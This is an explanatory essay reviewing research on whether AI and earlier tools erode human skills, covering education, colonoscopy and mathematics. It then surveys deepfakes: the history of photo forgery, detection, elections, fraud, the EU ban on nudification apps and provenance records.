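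Some defenders of continuity believe these tools did no harm, while others accept that people lost skills but think the trade was worth it. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, and hardly anyone minds. Satellite navigation may be a similar case, since a driver who always carries a phone may never notice the loss. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot (2020) tested 50 regular drivers and found that those who had relied on it more had poorer spatial memory when navigating without it. Thirteen of the drivers returned three years later, and those who had used it more showed a steeper decline.

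### What calculators and search engines did

Schools argued about calculators for decades, so researchers ran many experiments on them, typically by testing classes that used calculators in lessons and classes that did not. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart (1986) combined 79 studies. Average pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary teaching became better at pencil-and-paper mathematics in every school year except the fourth (ages nine to ten in America), when sustained use seemed to hold back their basic skills.

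Aimee Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies of calculator use in schools. Pupils improved when they could use calculators in the test as well as in lessons. Results were mixed when they took the test without one, but calculators had not held back their skills. The US National Mathematics Advisory Panel (2008) applied stricter criteria and accepted only 11 studies. It found that calculators had little or no effect on calculation, problem solving or understanding over periods of up to a year.

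Teachers had usually planned these lessons around the calculator, so the results may not apply to a child who uses one secretly for homework. Ellington also called for more research on how well pupils retain their skills.

The best-known work on search engines and memory is *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one of their experiments, people typed 40 trivia statements into a computer. Those who expected the computer to erase the statements recalled more of them than those who expected it to save them. In another experiment, people remembered which folder held a statement better than they remembered the statement itself.

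The paper's opening experiment found that after hard trivia questions, people were slower to name the colour of words such as "Google", as if the questions had made them think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) repeated this and 20 other social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* with larger samples. Thirteen of the 21 replicated, but this one did not. The paper's finding about saved statements has better support from Schooler and Storm (2021), who found that people remembered saved information less well if they had reason to trust the saving process.

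The modest finding that remains is that people make less effort to memorise something when they trust a tool to store it. This is sensible if the tool works, and it does not imply that their memory has deteriorated.

### Framing the problem and judging the answer

Suppose a shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20% and later cuts the new price by 20%. To find the final price, a pupil with a calculator has to realise that the cut applies to $120, enter 120 × 0.8 and decide whether $96 is plausible. If the pupil thinks the two changes cancel out, the calculator will not reveal the mistake. A pupil with a chatbot can skip these steps by pasting in the question and copying the answer.

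The claimed difference is that a calculator does one step that the user has framed, while a language model can also frame the problem and judge the answer. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses Shaw and Nave's term "cognitive surrender" for adopting a model's output as one's own with little scrutiny. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, the user keeps control of the reasoning. If people need practice at framing problems and judging answers to notice a tool's mistakes, surrender removes a safeguard that earlier tools left in place.

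The distinction is less clear in practice, because pupils could always hand over a whole problem by copying a friend's homework. Rismanchian and colleagues accept that AI has not changed the incentive to cheat, but it has greatly reduced the effort. On this reading, AI changes how often people hand over the whole problem, which could still produce a break in what they learn.

### A field experiment in school mathematics

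*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports an influential experiment on this question, run at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023. Nearly 1,000 students in about 50 classrooms took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered around 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, the teacher explained a topic, the students practised, and then they took an exam on similar problems without notes or computers.

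During practice, one group had only textbooks and notes. A second used GPT Base, which resembled ordinary ChatGPT. A third used GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but had instructions from teachers to give hints rather than answers.

| Group | Practice grades, compared with textbook group | Unaided exam grades, compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
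| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Dolan (2026) reports in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* that most students with GPT Base simply asked it for the answer. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time, but these students still believed they had learned as much as their classmates. Students with GPT Tutor thought they had done better than the textbook group, but they had not.

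GPT Tutor's instructions also included the correct solutions, so the two versions differed in accuracy as well as in how they helped. GPT Base may have harmed students by teaching them wrong methods, in which case a more accurate model would have been harmless.

A later experiment makes that unlikely. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked American adults to solve a series of fraction problems and gave some of the participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers supplied the model with each solution, so its answers were accurate. They then removed the model without warning and set three more problems. People who had used the AI solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who had worked alone.

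Part of that gap came from a design flaw. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass this check by copying answers. When they repeated the experiment with 667 new participants and an unaided pretest, the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. The gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often people skipped problems no longer was.

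The remaining gap was mostly among the 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, while those who asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. The groups had similar pretest scores, but people chose how to use the model, so the comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the difference.

The session lasted only about 15 minutes, which is unlikely to have damaged anyone's ability to do fractions. A simpler explanation is that the other group had just practised on 11 problems and the answer-seekers had not. Missing that practice would still harm a student with an exam coming up.

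### When AI helps people learn

Other trials suggest the opposite. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. They allowed AI in half the laboratory rooms, chosen at random. All the students then took a test without help, and nearly all returned about a week later to take another test and write a second essay, again without help.

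Students with access to AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the immediate test than those without it, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead, a difference that just missed conventional statistical significance. Rule-breaking during the immediate test was more common in the AI group and may account for about a fifth of the immediate gain. No one broke the rules in the second session.

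Most of the students who used AI asked it to explain things. Only 9%, or about half a dozen people, used it purely to do the work for them. That group's first essays earned much higher marks than those of students without AI, but their unaided essays a week later were no better. The group is too small to establish much, though the pattern matches what Liu and colleagues found.

Contractor and Reyes also averaged the results of 14 other studies and found that test scores rose by 0.19 standard deviations, about two thirds of the immediate gain in their own study. Many of those studies used specially designed tutors rather than an ordinary chatbot. *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026), for example, describes a physics experiment by Kestin and colleagues in which undergraduates learned more in the short term from a carefully designed AI tutor than from an active-learning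 class. In a trial in British classrooms, human tutors approved most of an AI tutor's messages without changes, but *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) acknowledges that measuring longer-term learning would need a different approach.

*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a meta-analysis, found no significant difference between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and those that used ChatGPT-4. Rapid improvement in models therefore need not cause an equally large gain or loss in what students learn from them.

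### Ten years of homework

Everyone in the undergraduate experiment had the same amount of time, but students working at home can finish early. To examine what students do in that setting, Rismanchian and colleagues used records of 3.2 million learning interactions from 2015 to 2025 on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform.

One study compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems on ALEKS, which require the student to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. If students were using AI to avoid work, they should have sped up on the word problems but not on the graph problems.

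Before ChatGPT's release, college students had been taking slightly longer on word problems each quarter, relative to graph problems. Afterwards, the relative time fell by about 2.8% a quarter, or 27% over 11 quarters. It fell by 31% in high school and 9% in middle school, with no detectable change among ten-year-olds, who have less freedom to use AI. Students taking a separate placement test also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

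This is a break in the trend, but its date is approximate, because the researchers got similar results when they moved it to any of the next three quarters.

In supervised tests, students' odds of getting word problems right also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 60% of students would previously have solved a problem, about 53% would now, though the true figure could be anywhere from 46% to just under 60%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, which is hard to explain by a change in the curriculum or in the ability of new students.

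Rismanchian and colleagues could not see which students used AI, and their learning times and test results come from different groups of students. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS, although a finding that students are bypassing the product does not obviously promote it. The researchers also assert that calculators and search engines caused no such loss of knowledge, but no comparable ten-year record exists for the arrival of the calculator, so some of the data needed to support that contrast is missing.

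The platform data and the undergraduate experiment may be consistent, because AI could help students learn more per minute while leading them to study for fewer minutes. In the experiment, students without AI answered about 31% of questions correctly before studying and 50% a week later, a gain of 19 points. Access to AI added four points to that gain, so students with AI learned about 20% more in the same time. If they had also cut their study time by 27%, and learning were proportional to time, they would have learned 1.2 × 0.73 = 0.88 times as much as students without AI. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different subjects.

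### The essay study

*Your Brain on ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, received far more publicity than any of these trials. Its 54 participants wrote essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, while electrodes on their scalps recorded their brain activity. According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they had written. Some effects appeared to linger when they later wrote unaided, which Kosmyna and colleagues called "cognitive debt".

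The lingering effect would set AI apart from earlier tools, but it has the least support. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) points out that only 18 participants remained for the last session, in which people who had used ChatGPT wrote without it and people who had not used it wrote with it. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) argue for a more conservative interpretation of the results in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*.

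One would also expect weaker brain activity during assisted writing if the tool was doing some of the writing. Someone using a calculator presumably shows less activity related to arithmetic, but that isn't evidence that they have forgotten how to add.

### Doctors who stopped using the software

For experienced professionals, the risk is losing skills that students are still trying to acquire. During a colonoscopy, doctors use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the screen. The software takes over part of an expert's judgement, though it is not generative AI.

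In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies performed without AI software at four Polish centres in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, according to Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*.

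The Polish doctors may have become less attentive because they were used to the software pointing things out. Zhou cites separate research showing that doctors' eyes travel less across the screen when the software is on. But the patients in the two periods differed in ways that the study's adjustments may not have fully accounted for, and the study did not report how long doctors spent looking. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested to the Science Media Centre (2025) that a heavier workload could be responsible, since the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived.

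Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used detection software, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows the share of 5,013 colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before | With software | After removal |
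|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, they did about as well once it was removed as they had before they got it, so they had neither gained nor lost skill. For experienced doctors, the margin of error rules out a fall as large as the estimate from the Polish study, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth.

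Both studies could still be correct, because the Polish doctors were switching between examinations with and without the software, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Even so, it would still matter to patients whose doctors use the software on some days and not others.

Evidence from other professions is mixed. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which software developers who used AI to learn an unfamiliar programming library did substantially worse on a later test without AI. In another experiment, an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Senior lawyers may learn more because they can already judge a draft, which would make the lack of first jobs an even bigger problem for beginners.

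### Do any of these experiments test the difference?

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't cannot isolate the effect of handing over framing and judging, because a chatbot takes over calculation at the same time. Experiments that vary how people use the same model come closer to isolating it. Contractor and Reyes identified six that randomly steered some learners towards doing more of the thinking themselves.

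| What researchers did | Effect on later test scores, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Gave students a structured sequence of prompts | +0.78 |
| Gave students written guidance | +0.22 |
| Told the model to withhold answers (GPT Tutor) | +0.18 |
| Required students to take notes | +0.13 to +0.14 |
| Gave students a tutor that guided them in steps | No clear difference |
| Gave students written guidance, in another study | No clear difference |

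In four of the six, keeping people involved improved what they could later do alone. This supports the view that how people use a tool matters more than whether they have access to it. But most of these changes make the student do more of everything, including routine calculation, so they do not isolate the effect of framing or judging.

A cleaner experiment would use at least four groups. One would work alone, one would set up each problem and let the model calculate, one would get the set-up from the model and do the calculation, and one would get complete solutions from the model. All would later take the same unaided test, which should include some wrong solutions for them to spot. If automating thought does differ from automating calculation, the group that was given the set-up should do worse on the test than the group that handed over only the calculation.

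The Polish colonoscopy study complicates the simplest version of the claim. The detection software only spots possible polyps during a procedure the doctor controls, so it resembles a calculator more than a chatbot. If it did weaken the doctors' skills, then a tool can weaken skills without framing the problem. Losing practice may have this effect whichever part of the work a tool takes over, and generative AI would then stand out mainly because it can take over so many parts at once.

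### Mathematics in 2026

Research mathematics is the clearest candidate for a sudden change in a whole field. Over a few months in 2026, AI began to solve its most famous problems. By November, mathematicians had an AI-assisted proof of the most celebrated one, the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. In December, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major question about the shapes of four-dimensional spaces. *Quanta Magazine* reported that by late November about half of new mathematics papers disclosed some AI contribution.

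That last figure is hard to interpret because a disclosure can cover anything from tidying the English to finding the central idea, and authors may have become more willing to disclose as the subject became controversial. The solved problems are better evidence of a break. Generations of mathematicians had failed to solve them, so nobody extending the earlier trend could reasonably have predicted several solutions in one autumn.

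On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published a joint statement, which Tao (2026) posted on his blog as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Howlett (2026) reports in *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* that AI had solved one of the biggest open problems in mathematics a week earlier. The medallists accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected to AI companies treating such problems as a benchmark.

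The medallists argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. A famous problem used to be useful because nobody could solve it without new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until a student could learn them from a textbook. If AI companies rush to announce solutions without a proper write-up or credit to earlier work, the field gains a true statement but may not gain the ideas. The medallists add that they often give students problems mainly to develop the students' skills.

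The Turkish students were in a similar position on a much smaller scale. Their practice grades normally reflected what they had learned, but with GPT Base they rose while learning fell. In both cases, an output stops being a good sign of understanding when a machine can produce it.

### Why proof is unlike most work

Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a computer then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the conjecture, but that usually takes far less work than checking hundreds of pages of argument.

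Automatic proof checking removes most of the work of verifying AI output, work that limits the use of AI in many offices. It also helps developers train models. They can have a model attempt a huge number of proofs and reward it for the ones that pass, without a human grader, much as AlphaZero learned from the results of its own chess games.

Few jobs outside mathematics have such a check. Programmers can test software, but tests cover only the situations someone thought of. A contract may look sound until a court interprets it years later, and a doctor may never find out that a diagnosis was wrong. A new theorem also needs no regulator's approval and puts no patient at risk. Mathematics lacks several obstacles that slow adoption elsewhere, so it is a poor guide to how quickly law or medicine will change.

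A formal check establishes that a theorem is true, but a person can accept the result without knowing why, which is the medallists' main concern. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that their objections "will not age well". He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that ideas about understanding, and even about what counts as a proof, have always changed. The classification of finite simple groups, for instance, already runs to thousands of pages written over decades, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to interpret AI's proofs as they have interpreted one another's.

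Nguyen's example shows that mathematicians can accept proofs that no one person fully understands. However, people wrote the classification slowly enough for others to train on parts of it as it grew. The medallists worry about the pace of machine proofs as well as their difficulty, and about whether enough people will want to spend years explaining results that a machine found. Counting solved problems will not settle this disagreement, so it would be more useful to record how long each AI-written proof takes to reach a form that a graduate student can learn from, and how many never do.

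## Forged photographs, edited images and deepfakes

A computer can check a formal proof, but no comparable test can establish that a video shows something that really happened. Deepfakes are realistic images, videos or voice recordings made or altered with a machine-learning model. Forgery is almost as old as photography, and newspapers and scientific journals eventually brought some kinds of it under control. People disagree about whether deepfakes can be brought under control too.

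### Recordings as a backstop for testimony

We depend on other people's word for most of what we know. In *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*, Rini (2020) argues that recordings help keep people truthful. Sometimes a recording directly corrects a lie. Richard Nixon denied for months that he had known about the Watergate cover-up, then had to hand over a tape on which he ordered the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry, and he resigned within weeks. More often, recordings deter people from lying, because anyone who describes a public event knows that a camera may have caught it.

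Rini worries less about people believing fakes than about people ceasing to believe any recording. She imagines a series of "backstop crises", in which a politician dismisses an incriminating tape as a deepfake and nobody can establish whether it is real. Eventually people would trust a video no more than they trust whoever supplied it, and liars would have less reason to fear being recorded.

One objection is that Photoshop did not have this effect on photographs, but Rini gives four reasons why deepfakes could be worse. Video feels more real than a still picture. Software can produce conflicting versions of an event in bulk, until people stop trying to work out which is true. It can also produce a fake quickly enough to answer a challenge. In 2016 Donald Trump's campaign denied that its manager had grabbed a reporter's arm, pointing out that no camera had captured it. Journalists then found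 two videos from different angles, which were convincing because nobody could easily have forged both overnight. Finally, people who doubt a photograph can look for a video of the same event, but they have nothing better to turn to if they doubt the video.

### What protected photographs in the past

Habgood-Coote (2023) replies in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse* that trust in recordings has always rested on social norms. We rely on a thermometer because people designed and maintained it properly, and we rely on news photographs because the profession punishes those who fake them. On this view, a deceptive deepfake breaks the rules of a practice that has already survived misleading edits and old footage with false captions.

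Early photographers produced many forgeries. Landscape photographers of the nineteenth century often pasted the same sky into several pictures. William Mumler used multiple exposure to add "spirits" to the portraits he sold. After his trial in 1869, the *New York World* asked, "Who, henceforth, can trust the accuracy of a photograph?" In 1985 *Whole Earth Review* put an edited picture of a UFO on its cover and announced "the end of photography as evidence of anything".

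The closest precedent for political deepfakes dates from 1871. After the fall of the Paris Commune, a short-lived revolutionary government, the portrait photographer Eugène Appert produced a series of pictures of its supposed crimes, including executions by firing squad. He photographed the streets, posed actors separately, replaced the actors' heads with those of real Communards and painted over the joins. He labelled the pictures with dates and the names of the people shown, and they sold widely as prints and postcards. It is unclear how many buyers believed them, but a historian in the 1930s still took them for real photographs of staged events.

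American newspapers routinely touched up their pictures too. The editor of a photography magazine wrote in 1898 that "everybody 'fakes'". Drawing on the historian Andie Tucher, Habgood-Coote explains that as reporters came to see themselves as professionals committed to facts, they turned "fake" from a neutral term for a technique into an insult, and news photographers followed. Manipulation had become less common by the 1930s, although the *New York Evening Graphic* was still printing "composographs", composite pictures of current events that often sexualised women.

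Changing the profession's habits therefore took roughly half a century, and a change that slow would come too late for the next election. The remedy also relied on punishments, such as a newspaper dismissing a photographer, that don't work on an anonymous forger with no professional reputation to lose. Habgood-Coote also pointed out that most deepfakes were unconvincing, including a 2022 video of Volodymyr Zelensky whose head sat off-centre on his neck. Deepfakes have become more convincing as the tools have improved, but his argument about norms doesn't depend on their quality.

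### How much a recording can lose

The philosopher Don Fallis considers the damage a matter of degree, in that deepfakes reduce how much information a video carries. But a difference of degree can be very large, as Bayes' rule shows:

odds after seeing the video = odds before × P(video | event) / P(video | no event)

Suppose we think there is a 10% chance that a minister took a bribe. There is a 50% chance that a video would emerge if the minister did, and a 0.1% chance that a convincing fake would emerge if not. Seeing a video then raises the probability of a bribe from 10% to 98%. If easier forgery raises the chance of a fake to 10%, the same video raises the probability of a bribe only to 36%.

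Suppose a news organisation checks the video, always passes genuine footage and lets through one fake in a hundred. Its approval brings the probability back to 98%. This supports Habgood-Coote's view that institutions can restore trust in recordings. But it also supports Rini's worry about recordings that no institution has checked. She notes that phone videos of police violence have helped Black Americans convince a disbelieving public. Witnesses like these would lose most if a video counted as evidence only after a trusted organisation had vouched for it.

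### Digital editing in the news

On 31 March 2003 the *Los Angeles Times* published a front-page photograph of a British soldier directing Iraqi civilians near Basra. Brian Walski, a staff photographer, had combined two pictures taken moments apart to improve the composition. Someone at a sister newspaper, the *Hartford Courant*, noticed that several people in the crowd appeared twice. The *Los Angeles Times* dismissed Walski and published an explanation on 2 April. Its rules already prohibited such changes, so it mainly had to enforce them.

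In August 2006 Reuters published a picture of Beirut after an Israeli air strike. The freelance photographer Adnan Hajj had copied and darkened the smoke. Bloggers spotted the repeated pattern within about a day. Reuters withdrew the picture, found a second altered image, stopped working with Hajj and removed all 920 of his photographs from sale. By January 2007 it had dismissed a senior picture editor and tightened its rules. Photographers could crop a picture and slightly adjust its tone, but not add or remove anything.

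Professionals still broke these rules. The organisers of the 2015 World Press Photo contest compared entries with the original camera files and disqualified 20% of those in the penultimate round for manipulation or careless editing. A rule against editing also does not prevent photographers from staging scenes or writing misleading captions.

### Copied images in biology

Biologists often use photographs as evidence, such as pictures of the bands on a gel that show whether a protein is present. In 2002 the *Journal of Cell Biology* began to screen the images in every paper it accepted. Staff adjusted the contrast and looked for sharp edges and repeated features. About a quarter of the accepted papers had at least one figure that broke the journal's guidelines and needed remaking. In about 1%, the manipulation affected the conclusions, and the journal withdrew its acceptance. Most of the researchers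 who broke the guidelines had probably been tidying their pictures rather than inventing results.

Elisabeth Bik, Arturo Casadevall and Ferric Fang (2016) looked for inappropriately duplicated images in 20,621 papers from 40 journals. Bik examined the papers by eye, and the other two checked her findings. They agreed that 3.8% of the papers contained such images, and that at least half of these showed signs of deliberate manipulation. The rate was 0.3% in the *Journal of Cell Biology* and above 12% in the worst journal. Screening probably explains part of this difference, but the journals also attracted different authors.

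Image problems take much less time to resolve before publication than after. Bik and colleagues (2018) found that staff at another journal, *Molecular and Cellular Biology*, needed about six hours to resolve a problem in a published paper and about half an hour to resolve one before publication. Yet *Science* and its sister journals announced routine screening with image-checking software only in 2024.

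| Forgery | How long the correction took | Who paid | What it missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retouched press pictures | About 50 years, from the 1880s to the 1930s | Misled readers and the people depicted | Propaganda and some tabloids |
| Walski's composite | Two days | Walski and his newspaper | Staged scenes and false captions |
| Hajj's smoke | About a day to withdraw the picture, five months for the new rules | Hajj, an editor and Reuters, while bloggers worked for free | Edits that leave no obvious trace |
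| Copied images in biology | 22 years from the first journal's screening to that of *Science* | Journals, volunteers, and scientists who relied on false results | Journals that do not screen, and images with no visible copying |

The quick corrections were of individual forgeries, but general practice took much longer to change. People found most of the digital forgeries because the forger had copied part of an image. An AI-generated picture of cells need not contain any copied parts, so a search for duplicates may miss it.

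### Deepfakes in elections

Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier (2023) examined three reasons to fear that generative AI would make misinformation much worse. They argued that more misinformation would matter little, because it was already plentiful and most people saw very little of it. They thought more convincing fakes would not matter much either, since people who want to believe a claim will often accept an old photograph with a false caption. They also doubted that personalised messages would be far more persuasive, and noted that the sender still has to reach the right people.

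Later evidence broadly supports their view of personalisation but also shows a different risk. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 British adults discuss political issues with language models. Tailoring the arguments to each person added less than one percentage point to their effect. But the conversations themselves moved opinions by several points, so AI can persuade people without personalisation or forged video.

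Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) looked at 78 political deepfakes in a database that *WIRED* compiled during that year's elections. Half involved no intent to deceive. For the deceptive ones, they concluded that someone could have made similar content without AI at modest cost, for instance by hiring an impressionist. Sorell (2022) had already argued in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections* that the technology was not particularly well suited to producing believable political misinformation.

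The 78 cases are a weak sample because journalists could include only deepfakes they had heard about and recognised. The database therefore probably misses convincing fakes and those shared in private messages. Counting cases also gives a parody seen by a few hundred people the same weight as a forged call to thousands of voters. A forger who could have managed without AI might still not have done so, since even a modest cost discourages some people. The study is good evidence against the claim that deepfakes overwhelmed the 2024 elections, but weaker evidence about later elections, because video generators have improved greatly since then.

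### Detection and fraud

Most people are poor at recognising deepfakes. Alexander Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies with about 86,000 participants and found an average accuracy of 55.5%, not significantly better than guessing. Cloned voices are particularly convincing. Sarah Barrington, Emily Cooper and Hany Farid (2025) found that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real person's about 80% of the time. These studies used older generators, and the participants knew they were being tested, so people may well do worse in everyday life today.

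Nuria Alina Chandra and colleagues (2025) tested openly available automatic detectors on deepfakes that had circulated online in 2024. The detectors scored 45% to 50% lower on a standard measure of accuracy than they had on earlier test collections.

If fakes are rare, even a good detector can flag mostly genuine videos. Suppose ten of 1,000 videos are fake, and a detector catches nine of them but wrongly flags 5% of the genuine ones. It will flag about 59 videos, of which about 50 are genuine. A politician could cite one of these false alarms as a reason to dismiss a real recording.

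Fraud, unlike political misinformation, only has to deceive one person at the right moment. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong made 15 transfers totalling about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate Marco Rubio's voice and writing style and contacted three foreign ministers, a US governor and a member of Congress. American officials said the attempts failed.

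Such attacks can succeed even if most people see little misinformation. The older precaution of phoning a colleague back on a known number before sending money still helps, because the employee does not need to judge whether a face or voice is real.

### Denying genuine recordings

People have already doubted recordings in the way Rini feared. In late 2018, opponents of Ali Bongo, then president of Gabon, claimed that a video of him was machine-generated. He had suffered a stroke and had not appeared in public for months. Rini thinks the video was probably not fake, but the accusation contributed to a failed coup. In September 2025, Donald Trump said a video of someone throwing objects from a White House window was probably AI-generated, although his staff had already told reporters it showed a contractor doing maintenance.

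Such cases show that people make false or doubtful claims of fakery, but they don't show that these claims usually work. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno (2025) tested this in survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real political scandal, and some then read the politician's statement dismissing the story as misinformation. The denial won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but generally not when they had watched it on video.

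Video therefore still worked as a backstop during the experiments, which ran between 2020 and 2022. That counts against Rini's fear of a rapid collapse, but few participants would have seen the realistic generated videos that are now common. Repeating the experiments every year would show whether video is losing this advantage.

### Harm that does not depend on belief

The historical precedents are much less reassuring about sexual deepfakes. A woman whose colleagues pass around a forged nude of her can suffer humiliation and threats even if everyone knows it is fake. Neither fact-checking nor greater public scepticism about images will undo this harm.

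Sexual images have dominated deepfakes from the start. Rini cites a 2019 count by the security firm Deeptrace, which found about 15,000 deepfake videos online, 96% of them pornographic. The early tools needed a lot of footage of the victim, so they mainly threatened celebrities. "Nudification" apps need only an ordinary photograph, so they threaten almost anyone. The composographs of the 1920s also sexualised women, but a newspaper had to pay staff to make each one.

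In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 46 women, about one in six of the female members, and four men to deepfake pornography. The sites hosted manipulated sexual images of eight of these members, all of them women. Another 22 appeared on pages that placed a link to a nudification tool beside their biography or portrait. Some of the other results were search records of pages that no longer existed or may never have contained an image.

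The audit could not measure harm to people who are not public figures, because their names are much less likely to appear on such sites. It also did not cover images that classmates or former partners share privately.

### The EU's ban on nudification apps

In 2026, European negotiators agreed to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual or intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. The agreement followed global outrage over non-consensual nudes made with Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, according to Khaleej Times' *European Union strikes deal to ban sexualised AI deepfakes*. The ban began to apply on 2 December.

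According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the provider of an image generator breaks the law only if the system is intended to produce the material it covers, or if the system's design makes such output foreseeable and repeatable and there are no reasonable safeguards against it. Users break the law only if they use the system to produce that material. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) lists filters, refusal training and ways to report abuse among the possible safeguards. It excludes cartoonish depictions and allows medical uses.

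Banning the tools is an attempt to stop people from making the images. Shultz and colleagues criticise earlier EU rules for relying on victims to find and report images, and for placing the strongest duties on large platforms although most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based abroad. The United States and the United Kingdom now require platforms to remove such images within 48 hours, which is still long enough for many people to save a copy. The EU rules that Shultz and colleagues reviewed set no fixed deadline.

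Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. But Mantzarlis (2026) reported in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* that most of the biggest sites were still accessible in at least two EU countries on the ban's first day. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) puts the number at nine of the top ten. Together the sites had more than 38 million visits in October, including over six million from the EU. The only one that seemed to have gone offline was subject to Estonian law.

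One day is far too short to judge the ban, but judging by visitor numbers, the sites would lose only about a sixth of their traffic even if regulators blocked every EU visit and nobody evaded the block. Regulators can have more influence over the companies that bring users to these tools, so the European Commission has asked Apple's and Google's app stores, Google Search and Meta what they are doing to stop the apps from spreading.

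Models that people download and run on their own computers are harder to control, because using them doesn't require a website or app store. The AI Act's original definition of a "deployer" also excludes personal, non-professional use, so a teenager who forges a nude of a classmate may fall under criminal law rather than this ban.

### How provenance records work

An alternative to detecting fakes is to record where genuine files come from. A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, that describes the file's source and edit history. Reuters announced in 2006, after the Hajj affair, that it was working with Adobe and Canon on a similar record for news photographs. The main standard today comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) and is usually labelled "Content Credentials".

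1. When someone takes a photograph, the camera calculates a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone changes the image.
2. It puts the hash into a record with details such as the time and the camera model, then signs the record with a secret cryptographic key. A certificate identifies whose key it is.
3. If someone edits the picture in compatible software, the program adds a new signed record that describes the changes and refers to the earlier one. An image generator can sign a record stating that AI made the picture.
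4. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signatures and certificates. If they match, the viewer can see the file's recorded history. A mismatch reveals that someone has altered the file or its record.

A valid signature does not prove that a picture shows what it appears to show, because a camera can sign a photograph of a staged event or of a fake image on a screen. Flaws in a camera can also let it sign false pictures. In 2025 a photographer discovered that Nikon's Z6III could put a valid signature on a picture it had not taken. The flaw was in the camera's mode for multiple exposure, a technique Mumler had used to make his spirit photographs more than 150 years earlier. Nikon suspended the service and revoked its certificates.

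Losing the record is a more common problem. A screenshot does not carry it over, and many platforms remove it from uploaded files. A missing record therefore does not mean an image is fake, particularly while most genuine photographs have none.

Adoption has grown but remains patchy. Several professional cameras can sign pictures, Google's Pixel 10 phone does so by default, and some large AI companies attach records to generated images. But in October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight social platforms, and only YouTube told users that the video was not real, in a notice in the description, where few would see it. One video is a small test, but it shows that a file can carry a record that viewers never see.

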